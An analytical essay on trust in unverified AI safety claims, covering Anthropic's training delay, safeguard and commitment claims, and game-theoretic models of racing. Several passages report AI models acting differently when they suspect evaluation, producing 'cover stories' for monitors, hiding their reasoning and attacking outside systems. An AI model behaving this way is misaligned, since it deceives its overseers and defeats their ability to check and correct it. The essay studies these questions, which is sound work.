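# Trust in AI Safety Claims That No Outsider Has Verified

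## What it means to trust a safety claim

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and governments, make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous those systems are and what the speaker does about the danger. For example, a company may state that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, or that its engineers monitor every training run. A safety claim about the speaker's own future conduct is a safety commitment. Outsiders can rarely check either, because the work happens in private data centres and the company decides what to publish about it. Customers, regulators, competitors and foreign governments still have to decide what to do, and they often rely on unverified trust, acting as if a claim were true although nobody independent of the speaker has checked it. People disagree about what, if anything, can justify this trust.

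A recent claim by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows the difficulty. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described steps the company was taking to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,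 2026).

Outsiders cannot confirm the delay directly. As Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. There is one piece of indirect evidence. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the sceptic believes that something in the schedule moved. But that belief is an inference from Anthropic's motives, since no outsider has looked at the schedule.

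Suppose a rival developer is deciding whether to postpone its own next run in response. It would have to believe that the delay is real and that Anthropic is not making up the lost progress in some other way. How confident it should be before acting depends on what kind of claim this is, why it believes the claim, and what it would lose by being wrong.

### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders are best placed to check capability claims, which concern what a model can or cannot do. Anyone with an account can try a released model, and some outsiders get access earlier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside groups (the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design) tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. It is still hard to establish that a model cannot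 do something, since a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. It is harder still when the model behaves differently if it appears to be under test. Suspicions of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of both 5.2 versions than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

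Outside testing does not always settle a capability claim. Anthropic treats a doubling of its rate of AI progress as a danger threshold, and it judged that using Mythos 5.2 internally does not reach it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3. METR's figure was for a somewhat stronger internal model, so both judgements could be right. Still, it is hard to be confident that the true number is under 2 when the best outside estimate for a closely related model is 1.9. Unreleased models may get no outside test at all. Anthropic has one that appears more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

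Safeguard claims concern how well a developer's protections work. Some are about as easy to test as capability claims. If a company says that its filters stop dangerous requests, anybody can attack the public product, and one success counts against the claim. Claims about rates are harder to test. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. Users can notice the drop, but they can't easily tell whether the filter has become more precise or more lenient. Finding out takes a large set of truly dangerous requests and a count of how many get through. Claims about protection against theft are even harder to test, because an outsider cannot lawfully try to steal the model.

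Claims about a company's internal conduct can't be tested on a public product. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, with rewards for success.) Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. No customer could have detected either fact. The next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after incidents of its own. Anthropic's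 two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the August news coverage would have had the wrong idea of who had paused what. Claims of this sort do leave records, so somebody with access to the logs and the staff could settle most of them.

Commitments are the hardest safety claims to verify when they are made, because no audit in November can establish what a board will do in March. They can be the easiest to check later if the promised act is public. CNN reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and anyone can see whether a new model comes out. The company also promised in November that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.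 That promise is specific, but outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps it. Safety research is exempt, and as Tech Trenches points out, the company itself draws the line between safety work and capability work. The promise to wait until "satisfied" is looser still, since it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

### From "it cannot" to "we prevent it"

A company can argue that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies made the first argument. Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might give extremists substantial help in making biological weapons, but that safeguards would prevent it (Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025).

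Relying on safeguards, rather than on a model's inability to cause harm, makes a safety claim depend much more on facts that only the company sees. If a model really can't help with a weapon, it can't help anyone, including a thief, and that stays true even if the company has a careless month. A dangerous model behind safeguards is safe only while the safeguards are on for every route of access and nobody has stolen the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Trusting the safety claim therefore means trusting at least two claims about the company, both of which have to stay true every day.

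Stein-Perlman's review of the evidence, as of August 2025, found large differences in how much the four companies gave readers to go on:

| Company | Evidence on filters against misuse | Claim about theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness | Protected against most attackers, but with many insiders excluded from the standard |
| OpenAI | A reasonable outline and decent evidence, somewhat less than Anthropic's | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no word on which attackers |
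| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Meets a fairly low security level: credible, and probably too low |
| xAI | "Filters", with no account of what they are | Safe from motivated non-state thieves: very implausible |

Stein-Perlman found the claim in the Google DeepMind entry on theft easy to believe without supporting evidence, because it was modest. A claim can be believable without being reassuring, and the claims that would reassure people most are often the ones that need the most proof.

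By November 2026 the dependence on safeguards had become explicit. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong protections in cybersecurity and biology allow Anthropic to offer it to all users. Organisations must apply for Mythos and be vetted.

Companies already publish a lot, and publishing more is only a partial remedy. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a defence is useful to an attacker. Anthropic removed passages from its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, some because they might aid misuse and others because they were commercially sensitive. Readers have to take Anthropic's word on which passages were which. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights a line from Amodei's September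 essay in which he admits, of Anthropic's long safety documents, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Who depends on whose word

The public depends on companies and mostly has no choice, since a person who never uses a chatbot is still exposed if somebody else misuses one. Governments depend on companies too, though they can at least pass laws requiring them to disclose more. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to delay its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House knew because the company "voluntarily informed the administration", according to an official quoted in Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

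Companies depend on their rivals' safety claims but have a commercial reason to doubt them. To give its competitors more than assurances, OpenAI published its internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The disclosure puts OpenAI at a disadvantage because competitors can see more clearly where it stands. However, they cannot recompute the numbers without OpenAI's models and test data.

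States depend on other states and have no higher court to appeal to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and that negotiation should follow. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about whether the Chinese and US governments could ever have good enough grounds to believe each other.

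### Honest and wrong

A safety claim can be false because the speaker lied or because the speaker made a mistake. Even an AI company with the best intentions can be mistaken about its own model, because developers train a model and then investigate how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

In its August post, Anthropic reported several such mistakes of its own. The company tries hard to avoid training on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, because doing so may teach the model to hide its real reasoning. It found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on it anyway. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. Its monitoring had also largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where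 the July incidents occurred. OpenAI similarly admitted that month that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. If either company had said in June that its monitoring was adequate, it might have been sincere.

Some errors run against the speaker's interest. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected one of its own summaries, which had put the risk from a new model at "low" when the body of the document put it at "very low". Two months later it raised the rating to "low", and in its September assessment of Fable 5.1 it attributed the change to greater uncertainty following the incidents. It seems more likely that Anthropic did not know the level of risk than that it was hiding something.

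A developer's competence may become a larger worry than its honesty. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, some of whom described advanced internal models that conceal their reasoning or produce a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, even an honest developer can pass on a false assurance because its own model misled it.

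### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes trusting a person as relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something, while accepting that they could let you down. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. Trust is also usually limited to a particular task, so somebody could sensibly trust a company to report its accidents but not to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

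Four things might give people some reason to believe a safety claim. Character-based trust rests on the speaker's honesty, values and competence, so people who have it expect the speaker to behave well even when nobody is watching. Incentive-based trust rests on the speaker having more to lose than to gain by lying or breaking a promise. Verification means checking the claim with evidence that the speaker does not control. A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because an untrustworthy actor would lose too much by taking it, such as holding back before anyone else does.

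Only some of these are trust in the philosophers' sense. Baier held that we trust people when we count on their goodwill, which is close to the character view. Russell Hardin thought self-interest was enough. In his view, trustworthy people look after our interests because they want the relationship to continue. Critics answer with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but few would call him trustworthy. Verification is furthest from trust, since monitoring someone more closely means trusting them less.

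A rival deciding whether to delay a training run may not need to trust Anthropic if it can rely on it. The difference between trust and reliance matters once circumstances change. Someone who relies on a company's fear of securities law should expect good conduct only as far as the law requires it. Trusting the company's character means expecting good conduct to continue beyond that point, and being let down more badly if it doesn't.

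### How sure is sure enough

Whatever the grounds, they yield some probability that the claim is true, and the listener needs to know whether that is high enough. Let *p* be this probability. Acting on a true claim gains *G*, and acting on a false one loses *L*, both measured against not acting at all. The expected result of acting is then

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero when *p* × *G* is greater than *L* − *p* × *L*. Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *L*, and so acting is worthwhile when

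*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. Suppose the rival developer delays training. It gains 10 if Anthropic is also delaying, because both get time to fix their security. It loses 40 if Anthropic keeps training. The threshold is then 40/50, or 0.8. If the rival is 90% confident that Anthropic is delaying, delaying is worth 9 − 4 = 5. At 70% confidence it is worth 7 − 12 = −5, so the rival should keep training even though it thinks Anthropic is probably telling the truth.

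The chance of an honest mistake lowers *p*, just as the chance of a lie does. Suppose the listener is 95% sure a company is honest, thinks honest companies get this sort of claim right 80% of the time, and treats every dishonest claim as false. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Even if the listener were certain the company was honest, *p* would only equal the threshold, not exceed it.

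Catastrophic losses push the threshold towards 1. If *G* stays at 10 and *L* rises to 990, the listener needs 99% confidence. If *L* is 99,990, the listener needs 99.99%, which allows one false claim in ten thousand. Hardly any claim about a new AI model deserves that much confidence. An outside audit can raise *p* without changing the threshold, but it would struggle to raise *p* that far. Refusing to act on a safety claim can also be dangerous, so high stakes alone don't mean that nobody should ever act on one. If disbelief means that everyone races, then avoiding the race is part of *G*, and if *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold drops to one half, however large both are. Much of the argument over AI safety claims is about these two quantities.

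### When trust is enough

In some situations, no amount of trust helps. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first in each pair, and the numbers are only illustrative. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by holding back. Becoming certain that B will hold back only makes racing more attractive to A, because racing then gains A an extra 2, compared with an extra 1 when B races.

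The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B will, since 4 is more than 3, and prefers to race if B will not, since 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If B holds back, A gains 4 − 3 = 1 by also holding back; if B races, A loses 2 − 0 = 2 by holding back. A should therefore hold back if it is more than 2/3 sure that B will, which is the trust threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding gain is 3 − 5 = −2, so A does better by racing however sure it is of B. Changing that requires different payoffs, which could come from penalties, from repeated dealings in which cheating now means losing cooperation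 later, or from players caring about more than winning.

Judging by their own documents, AI developers seem closer to playing a stag hunt. The 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all contained clauses, collected by Stein-Perlman, that let the company lower or drop safeguards if others did not match them. (xAI had no such clause.) This is roughly what a developer would write if it were willing to cooperate but worried that others would not. The payoffs also depend on what each developer believes about the technology. A developer has little reason to cheat on a partner who is holding back if it expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster for everybody, including the winner, but strong reason to if it expects the winner to be both safe and very rich. Saying "we will if they will" is what economists call cheap talk, because a developer that means to race can say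 it as easily as one that means to wait.

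## The case for trusting good character

Even when a promise is easy to make, a rival who knows the people making it may learn much more from it than from its words alone. Trusting people for their character means assuming that outsiders can often tell who would keep their word and report their failures even if nobody could catch them doing otherwise.

Trusting developers' character is also hard to avoid. Training a large model takes thousands of small decisions. An engineer who notices an odd result decides whether to spend a day on it. A reviewer decides whether an automated warning is a false alarm, as Anthropic's reviewers did, sometimes wrongly, before the company's August disclosure. No contract could list these decisions in advance, and an auditor who arrives afterwards sees only the ones that left a record. Even with a very thorough inspection, some decisions still depend on the judgement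 of people nobody was watching.

### Goodwill and competence

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier built her account of trust around this kind of discretion. One person trusts another with something she cares about, and the other has some freedom in deciding how to look after it. For example, a parent who sends a child to post a letter in the box on the corner also trusts the child to bring it home if the police have sealed the box, even if nobody mentioned that possibility. Someone with this freedom could also do harm, so Baier defined trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible ill will, or lack of goodwill, without expecting it. She thought people could trust firms and nations as well as individuals.

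Goodwill is of limited use without competence. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier described trust as including a belief in the other person's competence as well as their goodwill. Her example is a therapy exercise in which a patient falls backwards into the arms of another patient, who sincerely promises to catch her but turns out to be too weak. The philosopher Karen Jones also included competence in her account of trust, which she treated as a kind of optimism about the other person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones thought this optimism limits what we infer about how the other person is likely to act. That is pleasant between friends but could be a serious weakness in a regulator, because a trusting regulator will tend to read an ambiguous incident report charitably.

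The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets Baier's account beside a rival one from Katherine Hawley, who holds that trust requires a commitment from the trusted party, whatever their motives. On her view, a published safety commitment is enough to make a company something people can trust or distrust, but it doesn't settle whether they should trust it.

Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. The relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance. Shared concern for a common good and professional pride usually survive that discovery, but ignorance does not. A developer passes the test if the public would still trust it after learning how it really makes decisions.

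### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's case for its own existence depends heavily on character. In the November essay that announced the training delay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company can lower the risk from everyone's models through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public supervise the industry. His most concrete example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

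The argument requires good character mainly in the first company to adopt the practice, because that company must act before the market rewards it. Rivals can then follow for selfish reasons, to keep their staff and customers. Amodei also says that a company has more influence on others when it leads the field, and he admits that leading speeds the field up. Whether the strategy does more good than harm therefore depends on how well Anthropic's leaders judge when to press on, which is almost impossible to audit.

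Amodei's evidence is a list of choices that cost Anthropic money. He wrote it in October 2026 in reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, and Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protections against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The company's biology filters also block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own looser ones. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Amodei calls the spending ordinary business and defends the revision as necessary flexibility. Both lists describe the same year at Anthropic, so a reader's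 verdict on its character depends a lot on which items they weigh most.

Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026), asks why self-improving AI would be any safer if it came first from the "supposed good guys". The best answer is probably that people who care about the danger are more likely to stop if they find they can't control it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is reasonable, but it is a promise about a future judgement, and the only reason to trust it is the character of the people who would make that judgement.

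### Hostile leaders

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, makes a similar case for governments in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). A leader who is convinced that an enemy acts in bad faith can dismiss almost any friendly gesture as a trick or a sign of weakness, even if it is sincere and involves real sacrifice. Wheeler argues that meeting face to face can break this pattern, because two leaders may form a bond strong enough that each stops doubting the other's intentions and starts to read the other's signals correctly. His main example of success is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985 and two years later signed a treaty abolishing an entire class of nuclear missiles.

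That treaty also gave each side the right to inspect the other's sites. Personal trust may have helped the two men agree to these inspections, but it didn't replace them. Wheeler's argument is relevant to AI because a government that slows its own programme gains nothing diplomatically if its rival thinks the move is a trick.

### When checking backfires

Defenders of character argue that checking can damage the goodwill it is meant to confirm. This is a better argument than that trust saves the work of inspection, since a cautious outsider would inspect anyway. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested it in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students anonymously for a single round of a game. One student, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could leave the agent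 free to choose any amount or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents stated what they would give in each case.

A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose a minimum. But the students gave more when left free. With a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of 23.0 points when free and 17.5 when controlled. Principals received double what agents gave, so they could expect 46 points from trusting and 35 from controlling. With a minimum of 5, agents gave an average of 25.1 points when free and 12.2 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, the difference almost disappeared. Many agents who gave less under control said that they took it as a sign of distrust.

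It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this result. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, repeated the two lower-minimum versions with 476 participants and found that the damage from control was usually too small to outweigh its benefits.

The experiment also differed greatly from the situation at an AI company. The students were strangers playing once for small sums, whereas a developer deals with its inspectors for years and has billions of dollars at stake. The game limited what the agent could choose, but an evaluator can read logs without limiting anything. If the effect does carry over, it seems most plausible that individual engineers would resent the oversight and might become less willing to volunteer bad news.

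The average can also be the wrong measure when the danger is catastrophic. In the game, a minimum of 10 lowered the average gift but ruled out any gift below 10. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, improving the worst behaviour may be worth losing some goodwill among the best developers. Baier thought trust was compatible with some checking. *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on her work, includes among her examples of trust gone wrong both constant testing and being too afraid of giving offence to test at all.

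### Conduct on show

Most outsiders will never meet the people who run an AI company, so they infer character from public conduct, which the company chooses knowing that they will see it. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) looked at much the same conduct in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even conduct that looks like a sacrifice can be ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but an outsider could fairly wonder how much of a sacrifice the delay was.

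In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who ran offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to being the good guys, gaining influence and then acting more carefully than everyone else. In Habryka's view, the plan relied on trusting the company's leaders, and without that trust Anthropic was just another competitor in the AI race. Habryka felt only marginally better able to judge the leaders' character than that of FTX's leaders, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in fraud a few months earlier.

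The evidence is better now than it was in 2023, and the most useful part comes from people with little reason to flatter Anthropic. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before receiving any equity, which makes a financial motive unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly agreed. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, backed Coxon's account, as did Joe Benton, who had recently left the company's safety team. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which makes these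 statements hard to see as marketing.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is useful for a similar reason. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left partly out of doubt that the company was making the world better. The letter is highly critical, yet it calls the company's founding premise sincere and describes Amodei as driven by "an immense care for the world". This praise is stronger evidence because it comes from a critic rather than a press office. It partly answers Habryka's worry by making simple fraud less likely, but it leaves open whether sincere people will make good decisions.

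### When the people change

OpenAI's history shows that a founding document can preserve little of its author's character. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Amodei wrote most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing AI safely. He then left to found a competitor. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pushed back, and Altman returned five days later. Three of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were still on the board, and two of them resigned.

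Anthropic's answer is a structure meant to outlast its founders, described in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). An independent trust elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder. The structure protects the company from impatient shareholders better than an ordinary one would. But while the founders stay, it also makes misjudging those seven people more serious, and after they leave, outsiders would be trusting the rules and successors they haven't met.

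Personal trust between national leaders has the same weakness. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and Wheeler treats their bond as real. Within months Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil and the two countries were fighting. How much Sharif knew beforehand is still in dispute. In October the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew Sharif. Vajpayee may have judged Sharif's character correctly and still misjudged what Pakistan would do.

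### Good people under pressure

Self-deception is a subtler danger, because the people it affects remain sincere. According to Zarkesh, if Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The same belief gives staff a reason to think badly of competitors, since a trustworthy OpenAI would weaken the case for racing it. Zarkesh admits to seeing the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

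Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it. She means well, but nobody asked her to. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a former employee saying that many staff think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power", because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. People outside the company might reasonably question whether they ever entrusted it with that.

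The best reply is that honest people can correct themselves. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the statement back. Amodei has since conceded that the company could have handled it better. The episode suggests that Anthropic first settled on a comfortable interpretation, then was willing to give it up once others objected. Good character helped it change its position, but the critics were needed too.

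Benton's argument holds even if nobody deceives themselves. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers want to do what is right but feel their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, but they may take part in enormous harm by continuing. Competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck, and left to join METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside.

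This can happen even to companies with no selfish motives. Suppose companies A and B both care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and each thinks it is the more careful of the two. The table gives A's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, using invented numbers. B's estimates are the same with the two companies swapped.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5% | 30% |
| A races | 10% | 20% |

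Let *q* be A's confidence that B will hold back. The risk is then 5*q* + 30(1 − *q*) per cent if A holds back and 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) per cent if A races. Holding back is safer when 30 − 25*q* is less than 20 − 10*q*, or when *q* is above 2/3. If both companies are less confident than that, both race, and the risk is 20% instead of the 5% it would be if both held back. Now suppose A comes to think worse of B and raises its estimate of the risk if B races alone from 30% to 60%. Holding back is then safer only if *q* is above 8/9. A's lower opinion of B has made it harder for A to hold back, even though A's intentions are as good as before.

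Defenders of character can also find some support in this example, because caring about catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt, in which trust can help. Zarkesh adds that even an agreement with outside evaluators would leave ambiguities, so each company would still have to trust the others to respect the agreement's spirit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pledged to admit such evaluators, which suggests he doesn't expect rivals to rely on his character alone.

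### How much character can support

Good character can be a reason to believe that a developer's leaders mean what they say and will admit mistakes they notice. This matters when a company reports its own accidents. Character is a much weaker reason to believe that a safety claim is accurate, because a kind and honest engineer can misread a test as easily as anyone else. Competence helps, but Hubinger's admission suggests that nobody is yet competent enough to control superintelligence.

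The longer a promise has to last, the less likely it is to be kept. Suppose a rival is 95% sure that Anthropic sincerely intends to keep a two-year commitment, and thinks there is an 80% chance each year that Anthropic's leaders and the pressures on them stay similar enough for the intention to hold. If the promise fails whenever they change too much, the chance that Anthropic keeps it for both years is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61. Even if the rival were certain of Anthropic's sincerity, the chance would rise only to 0.64, still well below the 0.8 threshold in the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to delay its own training run.

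## The case for trusting incentives

Outsiders who cannot judge a developer's leaders, or who doubt that those leaders will stay, can instead consider what the company would lose by lying or breaking its word. Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) gives the best-known version of this idea, which he calls "encapsulated interest" because people who want to keep dealing with us have a reason to count our interests among their own.

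For Hardin, trust required more than interests that happen to coincide. A bus driver's wish not to crash protects the passengers, but the driver would have the same wish if the bus were empty. Encapsulated interest requires the passengers to have some hold over the driver, such as being able to take another bus. A hospital that pays for an AI model has such a hold, since it can switch to a competitor if the safety claims turn out to be false. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no business to withdraw, so a developer has a selfish reason to consider that person's safety only if a law, a court or angry voters supply one, or if the same dangers threaten its own staff.

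The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called confidence that rests on incentives "assurance" and kept the word "trust" for expectations that rest on someone's character. He illustrated assurance with a Japanese children's rhyme in which anyone who breaks a promise must swallow a thousand needles. If a device in someone's throat really delivered the needles after every lie, anyone who knew about it could believe that person without thinking them honest, but wouldn't learn how the person would behave without the device. Likewise, outsiders can rely on a developer that behaves well because it fears lawsuits without knowing what it would do if that fear were gone.

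Relying on incentives is attractive because it doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity, which is hard to observe. A company's revenue and the laws that apply to it are largely public, so a Chinese official and an American regulator could look at the same figures and agree on what the company stood to lose, even if they disagreed completely about its founders.

### The repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. That changes if the two play repeatedly. Suppose both have promised to hold back, so racing now counts as cheating. In each round, a developer scores 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. Each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, the round after that at *d*², and so on. If one cheats, the other finds out with probability *q*. If it finds out, it never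 cooperates again, and both get 1 in every later round. Otherwise, cooperation continues.

Cheating once gains 5 − 3 = 2 now. If the rival finds out, the cheat loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, and today those losses are worth

2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d* / (1 − *d*).

The rival finds out only with probability *q*, so cheating does not pay as long as

*q* × 2*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2.

Dividing by 2 and multiplying by (1 − *d*) gives *qd* ≥ 1 − *d*. Moving the terms in *d* to one side gives *d*(1 + *q*) ≥ 1, and so cooperation holds when

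*d* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*).

A developer that planned to cheat in every round until its rival noticed would face the same condition.

| Chance that cheating comes to light (*q*) | Lowest *d* at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

If cheating is always detected, a developer will keep its promise as long as it values the next round at least half as much as this one. If only one case in four is detected, it must value the next round at least 80% as much. The incentive to keep a promise therefore depends on the chance of detection, *q*, and outsiders can have good reason to believe a company on some claims but not others. Anyone can attack the filters on a public model, so *q* is high for claims about them. It is low for Anthropic's 14-day promise about new models, so the risk of discovery gives outsiders little reason to believe that promise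 unless employees would report a breach.

The value of *d* depends on patience and on whether there will be a next round that matters. A developer that soon expects a lead so large that rivals can no longer punish it has little to fear from losing their cooperation. Suppose patience alone would put *d* at 0.95, but the developer sees a 20% chance in each round that somebody will gain such a lead. Then *d* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and cooperation fails if *q* is 0.25. If the chance is 50%, *d* is 0.475 and cooperation fails even when detection is certain. Cheating might also make the developer more likely to win the lead, in which case it gains more than 5.

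Some developers seem to expect few more rounds. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as Anthropic's core business plan. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

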